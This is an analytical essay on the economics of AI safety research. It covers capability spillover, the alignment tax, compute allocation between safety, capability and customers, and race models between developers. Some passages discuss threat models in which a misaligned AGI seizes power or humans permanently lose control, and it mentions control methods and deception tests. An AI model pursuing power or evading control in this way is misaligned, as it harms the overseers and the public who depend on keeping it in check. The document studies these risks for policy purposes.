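*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), a study of robot control, shows how a safety score can rise with capability while caution increases much less. It measures separately whether a robot's plan would work and whether the plan tries to avoid danger. Between a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 405 billion, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5 to 52.5 percent, while the share with safe intentions rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 percent. The product of the two shares rose from about 0.2 to 27 percent, almost entirely because planning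 improved.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, across 72 models, newer releases broke safety rules less often (the correlation between release date and violations was −0.61), although progress varied between developers. But *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that when a new model replaced an old one, misbehaviour fell in five of nine product families and rose in the other four.

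All these studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether a given safety project made any model more capable. TruthfulQA scores could rise with capability because better models know more facts, even if truthfulness research had never helped build one. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that safety work is redundant than that it has spillover, since larger models would have passed the test anyway. This method can also miss spillover, because there is no correlation to measure for an interpretability project with no benchmark, even though its findings may change how every developer trains models.

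A developer could measure part of the spillover by training two models that differ only in whether the safety method is used, then comparing what they can do. The comparison would not measure the effects of extra revenue and reputation.

### A test for funders

A project with some spillover may still be worth funding. It helps if the safety progress it adds is greater than the safety progress that researchers lose because dangerous systems arrive sooner:

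net benefit = s − d × v

Here s is the safety progress the project adds, d is how many weeks sooner it makes dangerous systems arrive, and v is the progress the safety field would have made in each lost week. One unit of progress is what the whole safety field now achieves in a week. The figures in this table are invented.

| Project | s | d | v | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that detects lying | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | +1.9 |
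| Training method that also improves the product | 3 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Same method, but the lost week would have been very productive | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The training method brings danger forward ten times as much as the lying test and still has a slightly higher net benefit in the second row. Its net benefit is negative in the third row because safety researchers lose a week in which they would have achieved four times as much as they do now. They could lose such a week if the project speeds up the last stage before AGI, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Christiano thought that the weeks lost because of his own work mattered little, because few people were doing safety research in a typical week of 2018.

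The human-feedback dispute gives some estimates of d. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact of eight to sixteen weeks to human feedback, or at least four to eight weeks. If v is 1, the method had to add more than four to eight weeks of the whole field's work to be worthwhile. On Christiano's estimate of a few days, it had to add much less. Replaceability reduces both the benefit and the harm. If another team would have published the same method a year later, the project gave safety and capabilities only a year's head start each.

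Kapelko applies similar reasoning to a whole fund. In this model, AI developers pay a fee when they cooperate, and the fund spends the money on alignment research. A share ρ of the spending leaks into capabilities. The fund succeeds if safety reaches the required level before the leading developer has a commercial reason to deploy. However much the fund spends, this is possible only if

ρ < ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

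where α is the safety progress that a unit of spending buys, and κ is the speed-up in capabilities from a unit of leaked spending. Γ measures how far the leader still is from deployment, L\* measures how much safety progress is still missing, and τ is the time spent on safety research before a release. A fund can tolerate more leakage if deployment is far off, and less if much safety work remains.

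If τΓα is 1 and L\*κ is 4, the leakage threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent. With 10 percent leakage, the fund needs twice as much money as it would with none. With 19 percent it needs twenty times as much, and at 20 percent no amount is enough. These figures come from one simplified model with invented inputs. In a stricter version, where safety builds up over time, very large spending fails with any leakage, because the speed-up in capabilities grows in proportion to the money while the time needed to reach safety shrinks only with its square root.

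To put the threshold into practice, Kapelko sets ρ equal to the correlation from *Safetywashing* and proposes that the fund reject any project above a cut-off. But a correlation doesn't measure a share of spending. MT-Bench's 78.7 percent doesn't mean that 79 cents of every dollar spent on pleasing users go to capability research, and the figure for sycophancy is −66.8 percent, while a share can't be negative. A fund would have to estimate each project's leakage another way. A regulator who reserves part of a developer's compute for safety would face the same problem.

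### When safety costs performance

Many safety methods make a model worse at something else. The performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer is often called the alignment tax or safety tax. Training with human feedback carries this tax despite its commercial success. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first thorough study of the effect found that this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

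In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability a reasoning model loses through safety training. They trained the model on two versions of a dataset that paired 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One version had a short, fixed line of thought and a blunt refusal, and the other had long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and on 1,000 harmful questions it hadn't seen.

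| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on blunt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

In the experiment, reasoning training made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training on blunt refusals almost eliminated those answers but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Training on refusals that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The experiment covers small open models and a crude form of safety training, so it doesn't show that every developer would lose this much accuracy.

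Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that they eliminated the loss. At each step of training they compute the direction of change that improves safety, gₛ, and the direction that improves reasoning, gᵣ. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − (min(0, ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩) / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

Suppose that gᵣ is (1, 0) and gₛ is (−1, 2). The safety change would set reasoning back by one unit, so the formula replaces it with (0, 2), which keeps the rest of the safety gain. Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps. The method also trains the model on reasoning problems, so it may avoid some of the loss in performance by taking longer to train.

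They define the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. Funders should record rises as well as falls, because a rise means the safety work has spilled over into capabilities. The direction of the change also affects which methods developers will use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. They have a commercial reason to pay for methods that improve the product, so a grant for that work may change little. Grants probably add more where a method is easy to adopt but doesn't increase sales.

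### Controllable systems and misuse

A safety method can leave a model's abilities unchanged and still increase the danger by giving its operator better control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this trade-off in *Misalignment or misuse?*. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize power, since power is useful for almost any goal, but an AGI that reliably does what its operators want could help them seize power. This kind of misuse requires a fairly well-aligned system, because nobody can carry out a plan with a machine that pursues its own aims.

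Both halves of the argument depend on AGI being powerful enough to dominate humanity. Other critics of the first half argue that an AGI would often do better to pursue its goal directly than to accumulate extreme power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could do both, since taking over would take it little effort. They think the trade-off can in principle be avoided by an alignment method that reduces the risk of takeover without helping misusers, but they judge that many current methods plausibly do help misusers. They recommend work on robustness, on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and especially on governance.

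Some misuse of alignment techniques is already happening. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, note that the technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann still oppose halting alignment research because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm. They call for competition between models and for audits that reveal what a developer has aligned its model to do.

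### The case for stopping safety research

Some people worried about AI go further and want most current safety research to stop. They argue that it fixes obvious, manageable failures that developers would otherwise have to pay to fix before they could sell their products, and that the remaining failures will be harder to notice and understand. Without this free help, they say, capability research would slow somewhat, and the public would see more failures while the harm is still limited.

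One reply is that safety research is too small a field to speed up capability research much. If capability researchers outnumber equally skilled safety researchers ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capability work would increase it by at most 10 percent, so ordinary safety work presumably increases it by less. Even with the full 10 percent increase, AGI that was ten years away would arrive about eleven months sooner, and the field would have done about nine years of safety research, compared with none if it had stopped.

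The arithmetic is persuasive for the average project, but it assumes that a safety researcher can't advance capabilities more by accident than a capability researcher does on purpose. That assumption can fail if a small safety team's method helps sell a product whose revenue pays for thousands of other researchers. Another common reply is that size drives progress and safety research doesn't make models larger, but revenue also pays for larger models.

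Defenders of safety research add that stopping it would not keep others from advancing capabilities. A developer with unreliable models might try to make them useful by making them more capable. Christiano also warned that holding back useful methods could lead people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by faster and more abrupt progress when they realised their mistake. Researchers usually solve hard problems by starting with easier versions, so today's work on visible failures may be a step towards solving the dangerous ones. Opponents answer that few safety researchers can describe how their work on present models leads to a safe AGI.

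Some people who take a middle position would continue safety research but withhold results that help developers. Others would concentrate on problems that appear only in much more powerful systems, because solutions to those problems have little commercial value today and so would bring in little revenue to fund capability research. But researchers may need those systems to study the problems.

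## Whether safety can gain ground at an unchanged pace

Safety researchers can get more chips without taking any from capability researchers if the chips come from the compute that developers use to serve customers. Safety research therefore does not always slow capability research.

Gan uses his allocation model to calculate how much safety could gain this way. In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results depend on a set of judgments about risk, several of which come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and they are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

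### The equations

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The developer's total compute, K, doubles every six months. A regulator divides it into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers. In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent.

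Capability advances at the pace

Ḟ = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here xK is the compute that capability researchers receive, and φ(F) is how productive that compute is when a model of capability F helps them. Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period. If the developer halved x, it would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because of the square root in the equation, and because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels. The customers' share does not appear in the equation, so taking compute from customers does not change when the developer reaches any capability level.

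Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

Ṡ = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

The constant σ, which Gan sets at 0.086, is the knowledge that safety researchers add in a month when they have 5 percent of the compute. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this rate for any other share s. Half of their learning, such as what they find out by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of their share.

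The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e⁻ˢ

The term h(F) is state risk, which comes from running models at the current level, and k(F) × Ḟ is step risk, which comes from advancing to new levels. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later level. The probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

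### Raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent

If the developer moves 15 percent of its compute from customers to safety research, the safety share quadruples from 5 to 20 percent. Safety researchers then learn y(s) = ½ + ½ × √4 = 1.5 times as fast.

In a year at the old share, they would have added 12 × 0.0861 = 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies later hazard by e⁻¹·⁰³, or about 0.36. At the new share they add 1.55 units, which multiplies it by about 0.21. After one year, the hazard at every later capability level is therefore about 40 percent lower than at the old share. By the time they reach any capability level, they also know as much as they would have known at the old share if the same progress had taken 50 percent longer, or 27 months in all.

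Customers now have 30 percent of the compute instead of 45. Gan values their services by the square root of the compute behind them, so that value falls by 1 − √(30/45), or about 18 percent, during the takeoff period. If the developer keeps these shares throughout, his formulas give a probability of catastrophe of about 51 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe during the period almost doubles, from 25 to 49 percent, and capability research does not slow.

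### Why early spending is better

The developer can reach the same 51 percent probability of catastrophe with a smaller loss of services by doing more of the safety work early. If safety research gets a constant share of compute, giving up 11.5 percent of services allows a share of 14.8 percent and lowers the probability to 57.7 percent. In the best schedule Gan found for the same loss, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute. Its share then falls in steps, back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway up its scale, around month 15. This schedule lowers the probability to 51.0 percent.

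A much simpler schedule does nearly as well. If the developer gives safety researchers 25.8 percent of the compute for about the first year and 5 percent afterwards, the probability is 52.1 percent.

Early safety work has two advantages. Knowledge lasts in this model, so what researchers learn in the second month protects against nearly all the hazard that follows. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in roughly the last three months. Diverting a given share of compute to safety early also takes less service away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then than it will later.

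Both advantages could disappear if safety researchers became much more productive as models improved. Gan calculates that raising safety compute relative to customer compute over time could make sense only if their productivity rose more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. The result also depends on his assumption that learning responds to the safety share, not the number of chips. If more chips also sped up safety research, waiting for them would have some value.

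### When capability research is the cheaper source

A regulator who cares about customers may still prefer to take some compute from capability research. Suppose safety research has 14.8 percent of the compute and the regulator wants to add one percentage point. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. This gives safety researchers slightly longer to prepare for each new level, but the world also spends slightly longer exposed to the models it already has. On Gan's figures, the extra preparation matters more, and taking the percentage point from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers would. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, the longer exposure would matter more.

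The delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. If customers could use all of that compute, they would have 95 percent of the total, and even a few days' delay would lose them a good deal of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research (0.084 against 0.062). But a data centre built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, they would lose little service from the delay, and taking compute from capability research would remove more hazard per unit lost (0.111 against 0.084). The two sources are equal on this measure if customers end up with 63.5 percent of the compute.

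The choice also depends on how much society is willing to give up. This table shows the probability of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan found:

| Services lost, as a share of those in the takeoff period | All extra safety compute comes from customers | Capability research may be cut too; customers can use all freed compute | Capability research may be cut too; customers can use no more than 45% |
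|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

When the loss of services is smallest, keeping the pace unchanged reduces safety by at most one percentage point. When the loss is largest, an unchanged pace leaves the probability at 30 percent, while a maximum delay of about five months could bring it down to 14.5 percent. Customers then have so little compute left that taking each further point from them does much more harm, and extra safety compute brings diminishing returns. Once the loss passes about 30 percent of services, taking compute from capability research is the least harmful way to add safety, even if customers could use every freed chip.

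A developer that already devotes most of its compute to capability research is in a similar position, because losing one percentage point slows it less. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, a developer gives up less by taking safety compute from that research than from customers, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64 percent. If the share is higher than that, Anthropic would give up the least by taking at least some of any added safety compute from capability research, which would slow it down a little.

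This part of the answer depends on how the regulator values services. If their value rose with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the best constant plan would cut capability research from 50 to 37.9 percent, even where customers could use all the freed compute. Gan presents the square root as a choice about valuation, not a measurement.

### When safety work also advances capability

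The discussion so far has assumed that safety compute has no effect on capability. Gan considers a spillover in which a unit of safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio when it assumes that a 25 percent safety share would advance capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research.

Under this assumption, raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent would make capability research about 3 percent faster. The regulator could restore the original pace by cutting the capability share from 50 to 47 percent, and could give those three percentage points back to customers or to safety research. Safety can therefore still gain ground at an unchanged pace with a spillover of this size, but the regulator has to know about the spillover to correct for it.

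Not knowing about spillover does more harm than the spillover itself. Gan compares constant plans that a regulator must choose before learning how safety research works. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could have chosen a plan with a probability 5.4 points lower, using the services and time saved by the faster research. In the ten cases without spillover, knowing the technology in advance would have lowered the probability by at most 0.15 points at this level of services. On these figures, an auditor who could measure how much a safety project advances capability would help the regulator more than one who could tell whether safety research is productive.

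### What happens if developers race

The analysis above covers one developer under a regulator who sets all three shares. A rule that sets only the safety share would work less well, because developers could respond by putting more of their remaining compute into capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three developers who choose their own research shares while competing for a commercial prize.

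When a rule requires all three to devote 10 percent of their compute to safety research, they raise capability research from 50 to 58.9 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent. When the rule requires 25 percent for safety, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. If the three instead chose the common research share that was best for them jointly, with the same 25 percent for safety, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

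| Arrangement | Safety share | Capability share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| One developer, safety work done early, pace unchanged | Over a third, falling to 5% | 50% | 51% |
| Constant safety share, pace unchanged | 25% | 50% | About 46% |
| Constant safety share, three developers racing | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Constant safety share, coordinated slowing | 25% | Low, set jointly | 4.1% |

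The third row applies Gan's formulas with a 25 percent safety share and capability research held at 50 percent. The resulting probability is about 46 percent, lower than the 51 percent under the early schedule because a constant 25 percent share is a larger commitment. The 53.6 percent figure is higher because the developers race, which shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to just under 16 and adds back more than seven points.

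The model probably exaggerates this response because the developers' payoffs leave out revenue from serving customers. Developers in the model can therefore stop serving customers without losing anything, which no real company could do. The model still shows that the rule must include the capability share if the pace is to stay unchanged.

The 4.1 percent result comes almost entirely from slowing down. Even with a safety share of only 5 percent, coordination lowers the probability to 5.8 percent by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and extending the takeoff period to 69 months. Such a long delay is possible only if nobody outside the agreement catches up. If the three could delay by at most 12 months, the best common research share would leave the probability at 47 percent. An early, customer-funded safety programme at one developer lowers the probability nearly as much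 with no delay, although the two figures come from different policies and only one of them allows for rivals.

### The judgments behind the numbers

Four of Gan's inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example: a full-speed takeoff period of 18 months, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a 40 percent chance under strict regulation, and a lead of about a year over foreign rivals. The project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

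The 40 percent figure matters most here because Gan uses it to set the productivity of safety research. In the original example, it is the risk that would remain if outside assessors estimated the danger at each company and the government capped it. Gan treats it instead as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The resulting value, σ = 0.086, therefore depends on a guess about a different policy.

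The next table changes one judgment at a time. In every row, customers give up 11.5 percent of their services and the safety work comes early.

| Judgment | Probability at full speed | Probability with customer-funded safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 51.0% |
| Higher risk at full speed | 90% | 69.4% |
| Lower risk at full speed | 25% | 13.8% |
| Much lower risk at full speed | 10% | 5.3% |
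| A 12-month pause would leave 30% risk, not 40% | 75% | 43.2% |
| A 12-month pause would leave 50% risk, not 40% | 75% | 58.1% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months, not 18 | 75% | 25.4% |

When only the starting risk changes, customer-funded safety always cuts the total hazard by about 49 percent. The gain in percentage points varies because probability is not proportional to total hazard. The long takeoff period gives a much better result because safety knowledge has twice as long to build up.

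Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period has an even larger effect. He reasons that an AI that outperforms top experts could help align its successors if people still control it. If the state risk of the final models instead continues and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the probability at full speed is 99.98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 99.25 percent. If the danger continues at a quarter of that rate, the same share lowers the probability from 95.6 to 84.7 percent. If safety research is instead a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the probability falls only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

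Under all these assumptions, extra safety compute from customers reduces the risk without delaying any capability. Whether the reduction is large enough to matter depends on which assumption is used.

### Safety research that depends on restraint

A different objection is that compute cannot replace time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if development is twice as fast, researchers can use the models at each capability level for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. Researchers will then have made less safety progress by the time each new level arrives, which is dangerous if risk rises with capability.

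Gan's equations include the same effect and quantify it. To learn as much in half the time, safety researchers would have to work twice as fast (y(s) = 2), which would require 45 percent of the compute. With 50 percent going to capability research, only 5 percent would be left for customers. Extra compute can make up for lost time in this model, but the amount needed is large and grows as the time gets shorter. More compute may not speed up some protections at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that legislatures take time to debate laws and that institutions adjust slowly to new technology.

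Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other argument starts from the purpose of safety research, much of which is risk evaluation, such as tests for deception or dangerous abilities. They borrow a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, in which a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the highest capability level it knows how to handle. Evaluation can show that the developer is about to exceed that level, but this helps only if the developer can stop. They call the ability to stop, slow or steer development "capability restraint". Methods for controlling models that may be misaligned have a similar limit, because most of their inventors expect them to work only up to a certain capability level.

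In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard as soon as researchers acquire it, whether or not anyone acts on it. But if a better-funded team discovers that a company's next model lies to users about its work, and the company releases the model on schedule anyway, the discovery hasn't made the world safer. More compute for evaluation therefore helps only if the developer changes its schedule when the results are bad. Training methods that make models behave better don't require this, so they fit an unchanged pace more easily.

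Those who favour speed reply that safety researchers need stronger models, both to study and to help do the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. If safety research does depend on stronger models, slowing capability research slows safety research too, and delay helps safety less than it seems to.

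But a strong model can help researchers only from when they get it until the next one arrives. The reply therefore supports something like Bostrom's plan, in which developers reach a strong model and then pause. The AI Futures Project would similarly rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can make better use of each month. By contrast, when Gan's schedules slow capability research at all, they cut it mostly at the start, because an early delay postpones every later capability level while the existing models are still fairly safe.

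Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree largely because Gan's main scenario keeps the productivity of safety research constant. He also tests a threefold rise in productivity that leaves the total learned at full speed unchanged. In that case, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 77.9 to 62.5 percent, compared with a drop from 75 to 58.1 percent when productivity is constant. The safety share still helps, but more of the knowledge comes too late for the earlier dangers. A much steeper rise would favour the AI Futures Project's view, and evidence on how fast safety research improves with better models would do much to settle the disagreement.

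### How much to spend

Gan treats the customers' loss as a limit that a regulator has already chosen. Judging what that limit should be requires a value for the lives at risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that United States agencies use to set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of average national income.

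How much of this a country should actually spend depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of income, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses a cautious figure of 0.01. With a 1 percent risk and a life worth 180 years of average consumption, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

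His main case is more optimistic about how well spending works. He assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, half of which people could in principle remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Counting only the welfare of people now alive, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Including a future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

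Since nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on how much safety a given effort produces, which is the same unknown that Gan's σ represents.

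*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that a planner acting for society would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to be certain of avoiding existential risk, even on very low estimates of the danger, and concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which no one is offering to do. Jones's calculation is a better guide to spending because it allows for measures that are only partly effective.

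In Jones's model, the danger arrives on a fixed date and people give up some consumption for safety research, as customers do in Gan's. Jones doesn't ask where safety researchers would get their chips, or whether their work would change the pace of AI. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make both capability research and serving customers more expensive, so it would probably slow development somewhat.

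His valuation nevertheless suggests that Gan's main limit is low. The 11.5 percent loss of services lasts only for the takeoff period and comes to about 0.37 percent of the services customers would receive over five years. If losing control of AI killed everyone, lowering the probability of that by one percentage point would be worth about 1.8 years of consumption to each person, and Gan's scenario lowers it by 24 points. A society that accepted both sets of figures would want to give up far more than 11.5 percent. In Gan's model, a loss that large is past the level at which capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute, so a society willing to give up more for safety has less reason to keep the pace unchanged.

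## How competition limits what one developer can do

A developer that slows its capability research to work on safety may lose its lead to a rival. This problem doesn't arise in Gan's main scenario, where a regulator divides the compute. Without a regulator, each developer has to guess how its rivals will respond, and several researchers have modelled the result as a race.

### A race between two teams

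*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build AI. Each team has an ability, which is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

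Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Both choose safety level s. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent, which adds 0.01 × s to its expected value. But its AI is also less likely to work in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers that value by 0.005. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above one half. Both teams end up at one half, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent.

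The race becomes more dangerous if the teams know something about their abilities. A team that knows only its own ability sets its safety level at half that ability. The more capable team wins, and since its ability averages two thirds, its safety level averages one third. If both teams know both abilities, the more capable team can set its safety level only as high as its lead, which also averages one third. In both cases, the probability of disaster is 67 percent.

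This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, keeping µ at 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams and building trust between them would usually help. They also suggest directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. But they assume that every precaution slows a team down, so their model can't show whether a team could ever become safer without slowing down. A precaution that also improved the product, as human feedback did, could raise a team's score, and teams would keep it however intense the competition became.

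### Why three racing developers take 18 months

If Gan's three racing developers followed a common rule set for their joint benefit, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18.

The difference has two causes. First, the developers are competing for a commercial prize, which each is more likely to win if it arrives early. Second, a catastrophe at any developer ruins all three, but each considers only its own third of the loss.

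Gan compares the forces by means of a hurdle, which is the reduction in total hazard that a month's delay must bring before a developer will accept it:

hurdle = N × (r + κπ(N − 1)/N)

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The second term in the brackets, 2.5 percent, is what a developer gains from the better odds that come with a month's head start. It depends on how much a head start matters (κ, 0.075) and on the prize's share of the industry's value (π, one half). The hurdle is therefore 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only the discount rate, because the three developers together count the whole loss and a month's delay for all of them changes nobody's odds.

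| Forces at work | Hurdle | Capability share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, so the contest's share of the gap in the probability of catastrophe depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest.

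Gan chose κ, which sets how much a head start matters, to match the assumed 18-month race. At the chosen value, racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Nobody has measured how much a head start helps. If it helped half as much, the race would take about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

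### Slowing down alone, and sharing every finding

If one of the three developers cuts its capability share to 0.06 percent, the level that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. That is still a large reduction, but the developer gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, which falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent on Gan's formulas.

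When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, but speed up if the prize is small. Gan's reference case lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one developer.

Developers could also remove both forces by publishing every capability finding immediately. All three would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, bringing the benefits of earlier arrival and the hazard in the same proportion. Each developer would then weigh the two as a common rule does, and the industry would slow to the coordinated pace.

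Real releases are much less complete. A developer that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to go faster. Foreign rivals, which the analysis leaves out, can also read the findings. The result therefore doesn't show that releasing a model's weights (its parameters) while keeping the training methods secret would slow anyone down.

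### When rivals would hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government help. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. A hazard exists only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

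Suppose g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the danger, so the firms won't hold back permanently. But a firm that holds back while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would do better by holding back, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, the firms won't both race permanently, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

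In the middle range, a threat can sustain restraint. Each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other doesn't. The threat works less well if firms can hide their strongest models, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In part of this range, restraint lasts only if new models become public quickly enough.

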